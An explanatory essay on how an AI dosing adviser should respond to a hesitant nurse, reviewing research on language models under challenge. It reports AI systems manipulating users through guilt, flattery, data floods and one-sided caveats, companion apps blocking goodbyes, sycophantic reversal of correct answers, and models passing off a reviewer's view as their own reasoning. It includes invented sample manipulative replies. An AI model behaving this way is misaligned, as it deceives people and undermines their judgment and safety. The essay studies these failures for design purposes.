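In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous outreach nurse says that their hospital ran a service similar to Martha's Rule for years and received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people who were worried about a patient. As more people learned about Martha's Rule, they also began calling with complaints and questions about waiting times. The nurse still supports the scheme but wants those calls to go elsewhere, so that the line stays focused on patients who are getting worse.

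The scheme has placed little burden on emergency departments so far. Seven hospital trusts tested it there for about six months and received 69 calls in total, Healthcare Today reports. The trusts needed no extra clinical staff, and some of the patients went on to have urgent surgery or intensive care.

Delay is a more serious problem when a pause is built into every case. Two minutes matters little before a three-hour operation but can do great harm when a patient is bleeding to death. Time pressure also makes people skip the pause when they need it most. The crew of Flight 90 had waited about 50 minutes in the snow since their aircraft was de-iced, and they would have lost their place in the queue if they had gone back for another treatment.

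### What an AI adviser could copy

Some of these features don't depend on who uses them. When a nurse says "I'm uncomfortable with this," an adviser could suggest a pause without demanding an explanation. It could then ask the nurse to go back to the patient and look for something specific. It could also use the two-challenge rule to limit how long it presses its case, so that after a second expression of doubt it stops arguing and suggests that someone else take a look.

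That someone else needs to be a person or system with a different view of the case. Martha's Rule sends a different team because the ward staff may have made up their minds. If the adviser consulted a second copy of itself with the same chart and training, the copy would probably miss the lost lunch too.

Routine questions are harder to copy because the nurse may soon treat them as a formality. The Queensland question is less likely to become one, because a parent who has been watching a child for four hours may have something new to report each time. An insulin adviser could likewise ask when the answer is likely to have changed, such as after a meal or a change of shift.

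Other features depend on people's standing with one another. A first officer who challenges a captain risks an argument with someone who can damage his career, which is why an encouraging surgeon made such a difference to the medical students. The adviser poses no such threat to the nurse, so a friendly "please tell me if you disagree" has no threat to remove. She may even find it easier to be blunt with software than with a doctor. She is more likely to fear what the doctor or the charge nurse will say if she holds the dose.

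CUS also works partly because people use its strongest words sparingly. Nurses know that if they called every dose a safety issue, their colleagues would soon stop paying attention. An AI adviser has no such restraint unless its designers build it in, and clinicians already override most of the alerts they see.

The nurse can stop by herself because she is holding the syringe, whereas a person with doubts in a cockpit usually has to persuade someone else to stop. But she may not be able to prevent others from overruling her. When Adam Hart refused to start the fluids, a physician overheard his argument with the charge nurse only by luck. An adviser could have flagged the bedside nurse's objection and recommended that a doctor see the patient, but only the hospital could have made the charge nurse wait for the doctor's answer.

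## What AI advisers do when a person hesitates

A hospital could ask for an insulin adviser that stops arguing once a nurse has expressed doubt twice. In the best-known study of how an AI system responds to doubt, the system argued harder, though nobody had told it to. In other studies, researchers instructed an AI to persuade people, so their results show how well it can press its case but not how often it does so without being told. A few researchers have examined products that the public already uses.

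### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a case about a fictional clothing company with three brands. The consultants had interview notes and business data, and had to write a memo recommending one brand for investment. They could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as much as they liked.

Seventy-two consultants tried to check what GPT-4 told them, according to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Some asked it to clarify or justify a suggestion, and others pointed out inconsistencies. GPT-4 defended its original answer in three stages:

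1. It added statistics and other information that supported its conclusion.
2. If the consultant pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion.
3. If the doubts continued, it mixed more kinds of appeal, with claims about its credibility, further logical argument and attempts to build rapport.

When the nurse on the ward says she isn't sure about giving a patient twelve units, an adviser like this one replies with nine past readings and a comparison with similar patients. She says it still feels wrong, and it answers, "You're right to be careful, and I'm sorry I wasn't clearer. I've gone over everything again, and twelve is the best dose for him." After she expresses doubt a third time, it explains its method and reminds her that they both want him to have a good night, still without asking whether he has eaten.

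In the second stage, GPT-4 used phrases such as "You are correct in your assessment" while it held to its recommendation. Someone skimming the transcript could easily mistake this politeness for yielding.

The first stage causes a different problem. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, reports that GPT-4 gave users large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested. Each new figure gives the user more to check. If a reply contains 20 figures and the nurse needs 15 seconds for each, she will spend five minutes checking figures that may all be irrelevant to the patient's lunch.

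### Why accounts of the study disagree about its size

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244 instead of 72. Most likely, 244 people did the task with GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to check its answers. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, describes a companion study that much the same team ran with 244 of the firm's consultants, using GPT-4 and a fictional company with three brands.

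Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a newsletter from a company that sells courses on checking AI output, gives a third number, 132, for the attempts to check GPT-4's work. That would average fewer than two attempts for each of the 72 consultants. If everyone made at least one, at most 30 could have made three or more. So unless an "attempt" could include several messages, the evidence for the third stage comes from a minority of an already small group.

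The researchers also logged 4,339 prompts, which would be about 60 each if they all came from the 72. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 244 consultants in the companion study had nearly 5,000 exchanges with GPT-4, or about 20 each. The 4,339 prompts therefore probably include many from people who never challenged the model.

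### Was GPT-4 wrong to defend itself?

The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) objects to the study. He points out that GPT-4 is a 2023 model, doubts that the business case had a correct answer, and thinks a model asked to validate its answer is supposed to defend it.

The first objection is strong. GPT-4 is several generations old, and developers have changed how they train models since then. The study shows that an AI system can respond to doubt this way without being instructed to, but it can't show how today's models respond.

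The second is weaker. The task closely matches one from a 2023 experiment by some of the same researchers, in which the spreadsheet pointed to the wrong brand and the interview notes contained the information needed to correct it. Without AI, about 84% of consultants chose the brand the designers considered correct. Using GPT-4 lowered that share to 60–70%.

Downes's third objection is partly right. If a consultant asks, "Why this brand?", she is asking for arguments for the brand. But if she points out that two of the model's figures contradict each other, that is a reason to recalculate, and repeating the same argument more confidently doesn't address the contradiction.

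The study has another limit. If the researchers chose the case because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, they mostly saw it defend bad answers. An adviser that defended good answers just as firmly would be doing some of its users a favour. (Language models also often have the opposite fault and give way to users who are mistaken.)

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". This may be true, but the team recorded what the model wrote and didn't examine how OpenAI trained it. GPT-4 may instead have learned from human writing that people usually defend themselves when challenged.

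### Checking inside and outside the conversation

The companion study suggests that arguing with a model is a poor way to check its output. Candelon and colleagues sorted the 244 consultants by how they worked. About 60% used GPT-4 throughout the task, questioning its output and asking it to check itself. Another 14% kept control of the analysis and used the model for narrow jobs. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one consultant who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. The remaining consultants handed nearly all of the work to the model.

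The 14% of consultants were the most accurate. Some of those who questioned GPT-4 throughout were persuaded by its confident defence of wrong answers, even though they had followed the usual advice to ask it to validate its work. The consultants chose how they worked, so the most accurate group may just have been better at business cases. Still, unlike GPT-4, neither the consultant's Excel nor the nurse's bedside table can generate arguments to persuade its user.

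### Rational persuasion and manipulation

An AI adviser can press a hesitant person honestly or dishonestly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a way to tell the difference. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, is open about its goal, and lets the person think it over. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

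Guilt, fear of missing out and the urge to follow the herd are among the tactics that Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, warns about. An insulin adviser could use either kind of persuasion on the hesitant nurse:

| Reply to the nurse | Kind of influence |
|---|---|
| "Twelve fits his last three readings. About one in twenty of my doses turns out wrong." | Rational persuasion |
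| "Every other nurse on this ward has given my doses tonight." | Manipulation, by pressure to conform |
| "If you hold it and he gets worse, you'll have to explain that to his wife." | Manipulation, by guilt and fear |

The flood of data in the consultant study is harder to classify. Every figure might be accurate, but a person who can't weigh them all may give in without judging the argument.

Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as harmful even when it fails or leads to a good decision, because it doesn't respect the person's right to think the matter through. They contrast this with the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. If guilt pushes the nurse into giving twelve units and twelve turns out to be right, the adviser probably hasn't failed the EU's test, but it has harmed her by DeepMind's definition. She has also learned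 that her doubts lead to unpleasant conversations, so she may keep her next doubt to herself.

### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The topics came from public policy, finance and health. Each participant went through the same steps:

1. They rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100.
2. They learned more about it, either by chatting with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or by turning over a set of information cards.
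3. They gave their final position.
4. They decided whether to commit to an action in principle, and then whether to put money behind it.

In every chat, the researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal by telling it which side to argue for. In one version, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they didn't mention the tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The second version comes closer to showing what Gemini does by inclination, but Gemini still had a side to argue for, so neither version shows how it treats a hesitant person without an assigned goal.

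The study compared a persuasive conversation with cards that were also one-sided, rather than with balanced information. This makes it harder for the AI to look effective, because the cards could also change people's minds.

Gemini produced manipulative behaviour when told to, and the chats changed what people believed and did. The results varied with the topic and the country, so a developer who tested an adviser on investment decisions in Britain couldn't assume it would have the same effect on insulin decisions in India.

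Akbulut and colleagues' most useful finding for an adviser's designer is that the amount of manipulation (propensity) didn't consistently predict how many people changed their minds (efficacy). A person might notice and resist a clumsy attempt to make her feel guilty, but be persuaded by a calm list of facts without noticing that it's one-sided. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which the richness of a model's facts persuaded people more than tailoring the message to them did. Their own measure of efficacy counts every change of mind, so it can't distinguish the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary argument.

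A hospital auditing an AI adviser would need to count both how often it manipulates nurses and how often it talks them out of correct doubts. Suppose one insulin adviser uses guilt or false urgency in 30 of every 100 disputes and talks nurses out of 2 correct doubts, while another uses these tactics in only 5 but talks nurses out of 6 correct doubts. If the hospital counted only manipulative phrases, it would choose the second adviser, which endangers more patients. If it counted only how often nurses dropped doubts that were correct, it would choose the first, which treats nurses worse.

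### Steering with caveats

Businesses have a reason to tell an AI which side to take. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) examined chatbots instructed to promote sponsored books to shoppers. It found that the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language far more often for sponsored books, with a gap of 96 percentage points. Outright invention was rare, with a gap of only 3 points.

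The chatbots also worked against the alternatives. They attached caveats and warnings to the other books, or described them so flatly that nobody would want them. A version of the experiment with subtler persuasion reduced these gaps by different amounts:

| Tactic | Gap, standard persuasion | Gap, subtle persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring the pitch to the shopper (sponsored books) | 65 points | 33 points |
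| Caveats and warnings (other books) | 55 points | 38 points |
| Flat, brief descriptions (other books) | 42 points | 8 points |

The caveats shrank the least in proportion. They are also the tactic an insulin adviser could most easily use without anyone noticing. If the nurse suggests eight units, the adviser can tell her that eight may leave the patient's blood sugar high overnight and slow his recovery. Both points may be true, but if the adviser doesn't also mention the danger of giving twelve units to a man with an empty stomach, it has steered her without saying anything false.

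In theory, an insulin adviser has no sponsor, but its designers could still bias it by accident, for example by instructing it to "encourage adherence to recommended doses". The model might then treat each of the nurse's doubts as an obstacle to its task.

### A robot that told people to continue

Unlike these systems, a robot at the University of Manitoba in Canada had almost no arguments to offer. Denise Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2016) named their paper on obedience to robots after one of the robot's lines, "Please continue, we need more data."

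In an experiment that the same laboratory first reported in 2013, 27 people renamed computer files by hand in increasingly large batches. They knew they could stop at any time. When someone objected or tried to quit, the experimenter told them to continue, more firmly each time. The experimenter was a man in a lab coat for 14 people and a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden researcher for the other 13.

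Twelve of the 14 people with the human experimenter kept renaming files for the full 80 minutes, compared with 6 of the 13 with the robot. Some people argued with the robot or suggested that it was malfunctioning, then went back to the task.

The robot got nearly half of these reluctant people to continue without giving them any real reason, although a person was more successful. The groups were very small, and the stakes were low. Participants also knew that the robot was part of a university experiment, so they may have been obeying the university. Similarly, a nurse might defer to an insulin adviser because her hospital installed it and she assumes her managers want her to follow it.

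### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. In ordinary use, an app may try to keep a user talking when she says goodnight. She has announced a decision that the app's maker has an interest in changing, although the app isn't an adviser in the usual sense and she isn't hesitating over a recommendation.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues (2025) tested how six real companion apps replied to 1,200 farewells, 200 for each app. GPT-4o played the users, chatting for a while and then saying it was leaving. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for instance, the companion made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at a secret or a photo it wanted to share, ignored the goodbye, or described itself grabbing the user's arm.

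| App | Farewells that got a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37%. Flourish, a wellbeing app, never showed the behaviour, so building a friendly chatbot doesn't inevitably produce it.

The researchers then tried the same tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some of the tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured only conversation length would count the tactics as a success, and might not connect them to the customers who left a month later.

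People don't always object to such treatment, or even notice it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed people about manipulative designs in chatbots and found that participants sometimes accepted these designs as ordinary assistance. Participants also disagreed about whether to blame the company, the model or the user. A hospital that waits for nurses to complain about an AI adviser that pressures them may therefore hear from only some of those affected.

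### What happens in real Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million real conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers used an AI tool to classify and summarise the conversations so that they didn't read private messages themselves. They were looking for "disempowerment", which they define as a person ending up with inaccurate beliefs, judgments that don't reflect her values, or actions that go against those values.

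A transcript rarely reveals what someone went on to do, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, in which a conversation could distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Anthropic's own summary of the research gives more precise figures:

| Severe potential for | How often |
|---|---|
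| Distorted beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Handing moral judgments to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over actions that depend on personal values | About 1 in 6,000 |

These shares are small, but the number of conversations is very large, and a million of them would include roughly 770 of the first type. These would be concentrated in certain topics, especially relationships, lifestyle and health. Many other conversations are about topics such as computer code, so the overall rate understates the risk for someone who asks whether to leave her husband.

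In most of the cases Sharma and colleagues found, Claude did not pressure the user. It confirmed some users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, labelled some users' partners "toxic", and wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. These users did not resist. Many asked repeatedly for the next line, and some called the AI "Master".

In a few of the conversations, users expressed unease, but only after they had acted. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and came back to say they regretted it. The researchers quote phrases such as "I should have listened to my own intuition." An adviser can override a person's doubt without arguing against it, by supplying a finished answer before she has had time to notice the doubt. A syringe that a machine has already filled with twelve units might override the nurse's doubt in the same way.

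Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to other conversations. According to Anthropic's summary, ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's judgments or scripts. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

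The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The trend and the ratings both come from conversations that users chose to send as feedback, and the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which had the data and an interest in the result. It is somewhat reassuring that they published unflattering findings about their employer's product.

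### What developers reward

Those thumbs-ups can affect how the next model behaves. Developers commonly train a "preference model" to predict which of two replies people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On invented prompts, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for disempowerment.

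Research on persuasion can build in a similar preference from the start. Ritam Dutt and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recognise how people resist persuasion, using conversations in which someone asked a stranger to donate to a children's charity and others in which buyers and sellers haggled. The kinds of resistance it learned to label include hesitating and asking for information. An insulin adviser could use these labels to decide when to pause or ask a question. But a developer who wanted more donations, or more accepted doses, could use them to pick the argument most likely to overcome each kind of doubt.

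The choice of goal would matter even in a well-intentioned hospital with no sponsors. Suppose the hospital scores the adviser by how often nurses give the dose it first recommended. On the invented ward with 1,000 recommendations, an adviser that persuaded every hesitant nurse to go ahead would score 1,000. One that asked each of them a question, and so caught the 30 wrong doses they had doubted, would score 970. The hospital would reward the adviser that let 30 more patients get the wrong dose.

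## Can language models tell a sound objection from mere pressure?

An adviser that always yielded to hesitant nurses would be no better than one that always persuaded them to go ahead. On the hypothetical ward, always yielding would stop all 30 wrong doses that nurses doubted, but also all 190 correct doses they doubted.

Language models often give way to pressure. This sycophancy probably comes partly from training on people's ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simply asking "Are you sure?" led ten language models to abandon correct answers.

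### What a rate of yielding leaves out

Many tests of sycophancy report only how often a model abandons a correct answer. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though nobody could correct it. It would still recommend twelve units of insulin after the nurse told it that the patient had thrown up his lunch. Counting only how often a model accepts a valid correction has the opposite flaw, because a model that agreed with everyone would get a perfect score.

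Basta and colleagues measured both rates in seven models from four companies. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They asked each model about 1,860 questions in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics, and kept the ones it answered the same way four times out of four.
2. They sorted these into questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, and used up to 150 of each.
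3. A simulated user disagreed with the model and named another answer. If the model had been right, the user's answer was wrong. If the model had been wrong, the user's answer was right.
4. They recorded how often the model adopted the user's answer.

The user's wording was otherwise the same in both cases, except for the books the user cited in some conversations. There were about 23,000 conversations in total.

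The analysis uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. The hit rate, H, is how often the model concedes when the user is right. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often it concedes when the user is wrong. Two formulas combine them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. d′ measures discrimination, or how much more readily the model changes its answer when the user is right than when the user is wrong. It is 0 if the model changes its answer equally often in both cases. c measures how readily the model changes its answer overall, and is negative if the model changes it easily and positive if the model tends to keep it.

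When the user claimed to be an expert, for example by saying "I work in this field", OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna conceded to 60.8% of users who were right and 6.7% of users who were wrong. The calculation is:

- z(0.608) = 0.274 and z(0.067) = −1.499
- d′ = 0.274 − (−1.499) = 1.77
- c = −½ × (0.274 − 1.499) = 0.61

Basta and colleagues give 1.75 and 0.60, because they apply a small correction that keeps the formulas usable when a rate is 0% or 100%. These are their results for five of the models when the user claimed expertise:

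| Model | Concedes when user is right (H) | Concedes when user is wrong (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 56% | 5% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 7% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 88% | 62% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 82% | 0.48 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 97% | Not reliable | Not reliable |

Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, conceded in 96–100% of conversations under every kind of pressure, whether the user was right or wrong. It would have come first in a test that counted only accepted corrections. Its answers weren't simply unstable, since it changed only 4% of its correct ones when the user just asked it to double-check. The two GPT-6 models had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure, while DeepSeek and Mistral's three Ministral models stayed below 0.9.

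The ratio of H to F works like the likelihood ratio for a nurse's hesitation. GPT-6 Luna was about nine times as likely to give way to an expert who was right as to one who was wrong. For Ministral 3 3B the ratio was only 1.4, so a hospital could learn very little from a change in that model's answer.

These figures don't show that GPT-6 can recognize when a person has a good point. The simulated users gave no arguments, and the model told the two cases apart mainly by checking the answer they named. The users who were right and the users who were wrong also challenged the model on different questions, which may have differed in difficulty.

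### Citations, repetition and stronger words

Some simulated users cited a textbook without describing its contents. Users who were right cited real books, and users who were wrong cited invented ones, such as Kilbride's *Foundations of Clinical Pharmacology*. The models could not look up any of these books.

Citations made five of the seven models more likely to concede than plain disagreement did, and made four models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. DeepSeek abandoned 55% of its correct answers when users simply disagreed and 97% when they cited a book that doesn't exist. A hospital AI adviser with this weakness might drop a correct dose recommendation because a nurse cited a half-remembered guideline.

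Forceful wording had much less effect. "That answer is simply unacceptable" was generally no more effective than "I disagree with that", and the GPT-6 models conceded less often as the wording got stronger. Repetition had more effect on these models. When users repeated the same answer up to five times, GPT-6 Luna conceded to 25% of those who were wrong, though it also conceded to 83% of those who were right.

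Models that abandoned correct answers didn't necessarily break rules. In a second experiment, the same seven models acted as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the customer's identity. Five of them, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation, however hard the customer pushed. Ministral 3 3B changed the address in 36% of the unconfirmed conversations in which the customer claimed authority. All 30 scenarios came from one template, but the results suggest that even a very agreeable model can follow a clear rule when the system reports whether the condition has been met. An insulin adviser rarely gets such a report, because no system on the ward confirms whether a nurse's doubt is correct.

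### Telling a model to revise only on evidence

Basta and colleagues also tried instructing three of the models to re-check an answer in response to insistence or a claim of expertise, but to change it only if an argument or fact held up.

The instruction mostly made GPT-6 Luna less likely to concede, whether the user was right or wrong. With users who claimed expertise, its false-alarm rate fell from 7% to under 1%, but its hit rate also fell, from 61% to 32%. Discrimination barely changed, while c rose from 0.60 to 1.40. With the same kind of user, Llama's rate of conceding fell from 97% to 11% when the user was wrong and from 99% to 38% when the user was right. Of the three models, only Llama improved in discrimination, and part of that gain may just reflect how extreme its initial rates were. The instruction hardly changed how often Ministral 3 3B conceded.

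A more stubborn adviser isn't always a worse one, because most doubts on the invented ward are about right doses. Suppose each of the 220 hesitant nurses named a different dose, which was right whenever the adviser's was wrong. If the models behaved as they did with self-described experts, the results would be roughly:

| Adviser | Wrong doses corrected (out of 30) | Right doses abandoned (out of 190) |
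|---|---|---|
| Never concedes | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna with the instruction | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 | 13 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 26 | 118 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 185 |

GPT-6 Luna would produce slightly more right doses in total with the instruction, but it would correct more of the wrong ones without it. Those corrections matter more if a wrong dose does much more harm than losing a right one. A hospital can use the instruction to choose between leaving more wrong doses uncorrected and losing more right ones. To reduce both mistakes, the model would have to get better at telling sound objections from mere pressure, and Basta and colleagues think that probably requires giving models a way to check what users tell them.

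### Who can move an auditor's estimate

The simulated users in those conversations always named an answer, but someone with a doubt may indicate only which way the answer should change, as when a nurse says, "Twelve's quite a lot." *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested challenges of this kind in accounting.

Each model played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer, and estimated how much the company should set aside for a cost such as unpaid bills or warranty claims. Management's figure was always lower than the audit team expected. The model was then told that either the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer considered its estimate too high or too low. It was also told that there was no new information and that it should reconsider.

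Wang used eight models, some with more than one reasoning setting, for twelve set-ups in all. The table gives the share of trials in which six of them changed their estimate after "too high" and after "too low":

| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's finance chief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17% / 94% | 0% / 36% | 0% / 31% | 0% / 3% |
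| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% / 44% | 14% / 33% | 6% / 17% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75% / 100% | 6% / 0% | 14% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% / 100% | 56% / 81% | 64% / 81% | 42% / 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 100% / 100% | 53% / 97% | 94% / 100% | 0% / 6% |

The partner moved at least some estimates in all twelve set-ups, and the fellow associate and the outside reviewer did so in eleven. The finance chief, who had an interest in a lower figure, never got a GPT-6 model, Opus or Sonnet to reduce an estimate, but Haiku and Qwen lowered theirs in a minority of trials. The models seem to have distinguished people by whether they had a stake in the outcome, not by whether they were insiders, since the outside reviewer moved the estimates about as much as a colleague did.

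The models changed their estimates less when the challenger hinted at a reward, whether the partner mentioned a coming promotion or the finance chief mentioned a job opening. Many models described the hint as a threat to the auditor's independence, particularly when it came from the client.

The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost entirely towards the larger, more cautious figure. Sonnet moved towards whatever figure its partner preferred, so partners with opposite hunches would have got opposite revisions from the same evidence. If an insulin adviser also moved almost entirely towards caution, and treated lower doses as the cautious choice, "Twelve's quite a lot" might get it to lower the dose, but "Is twelve enough?" would not get it to raise the dose. Patients would then tend to get too little insulin.

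The cases had no correct estimate, so the experiment measures how much the models changed their estimates, not how accurate those estimates were. But the models could clearly respond to evidence. Before any challenge, most of them gave much lower estimates when documents supported management's explanation than when they had only the explanation.

When a challenger led a model to change its estimate, the model usually justified the new figure by working it out afresh from the case materials, and mentioned the challenger in only a minority of cases. Wang warns that a model can present a reviewer's opinion as its own reasoning. On the ward, a doctor might read that the nurse and the adviser both favour eight units and take this for two opinions, when the adviser had only repeated the nurse's.

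### "I suspect you are wrong, rethink"

The challenge that most resembles unease in these experiments comes from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026). It includes neither a reason nor a preferred answer.

Models read short descriptions of claims about cause and effect, and judged whether the reasoning was valid, flawed or ambiguous. For example, a claim might credit a treatment for a difference that came from how ill the patients already were. After each judgment, the user wrote something like "I suspect you are wrong, rethink," whether or not the model had been right. Newer models have since replaced all five that Chang tested in this way:

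| Model | Right at first | Right after the challenge | Right answers it dropped | Wrong answers it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected all of its mistakes, but it had made only about ten in roughly 300 cases, and it also abandoned three quarters of its right answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually kept its wrong answers and dropped its right ones. It may have moved towards the same label regardless of its first answer, though the flip rates alone can't confirm this.

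GPT-5.2 was far more selective, but the challenge still made it less accurate. Out of 1,000 judgments, it would start with 878 right and 122 wrong, then change about 112 of the right ones to wrong and correct about 79 of the wrong ones. Challenging every judgment does more harm when the adviser is more accurate to begin with. At the same two rates, an adviser that started out right 95% of the time would lose about 121 right answers per 1,000 and correct only 32 wrong ones.

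A nurse's doubt, however, is selective. Chang's user challenged every answer, so a challenge was no evidence that the answer was wrong. If nurses hesitate three times as often over wrong doses as over right ones, their hesitation gives an adviser some reason to reconsider. "I suspect you are wrong" is also a stronger statement than "I'm not sure about this one", and a model might respond differently to the weaker remark.

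### Worried carers with and without a request

In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a carer's worry on a model's advice from the effect of the carer's request. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines and reference works, in which a carer asks for advice about an older parent, a child or an animal. Another language model played the carer for up to five turns, and the medical facts stayed the same throughout.

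Some carers just asked for advice and followed up on it. Others had a particular manner, such as expressing fear and guilt, insisting that they knew the patient best, or stressing what they could realistically manage. A further group asked for a specific course of action that the guidelines considered worse. The table shows how often the advice became inappropriate by the fifth turn, in cases where the model had first advised a neutral carer well:

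| Model | Neutral carer | Distinctive manner, no request | Request for worse care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4% | 6% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 20% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 23% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41% | 46% | 75% |

The carer's manner added 2 to 7 percentage points to the neutral rate, and a request for the wrong treatment added 10 to 51. The middle column averages five manners, only one of which was distress, so it is a rough guide to the effect of worry alone. Still, it suggests that a carer who says she is frightened is much less likely to lead a model into error than one who calmly makes that request.

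Most models resisted at first. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of its first replies to carers who wanted worse care, rising to 42% after one more exchange. In one conversation, it offered an unnecessary acid-reducing drug for a baby spitting up, while still listing its medical objections.

The exact rates depend heavily on an AI judge, GPT-6 Luna. By its ratings of a matched set of conversations, a request for worse care raised the failure rate by 46.7 percentage points. By the ratings of two medical trainees who reviewed the same conversations, the rise was 20.0 and 16.7 points.

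In a set of cases about older people, requests for worse care raised the model's failure rate by about 35 points when they came from the patient and 33 when they came from the patient's adult child. A patient may have a right to choose worse treatment for himself, but his child doesn't automatically have the right to choose it for him. An adviser that treats both requests alike is responding to whoever is typing, whether or not that person has the right to decide.

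The experiment can't show whether the models make good use of worry. In the Melbourne children's hospital, a carer's worry predicted intensive care. In this experiment, every carer of a given patient had the same facts, so the fearful ones knew no more than the neutral ones, and a model could ignore their fear without losing any information.

### Arguments that go on

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested much longer arguments. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who never gave up a false belief, and it replied to whatever the tested model had just written for up to 25 turns. The test covered 100 questions based on a factual mistake and 100 requests for advice based on a stereotype. A model counted as collapsing only if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

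| Model | Factual mistakes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for factual mistakes include a few cases (2–8% per model) in which the model didn't have the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own.

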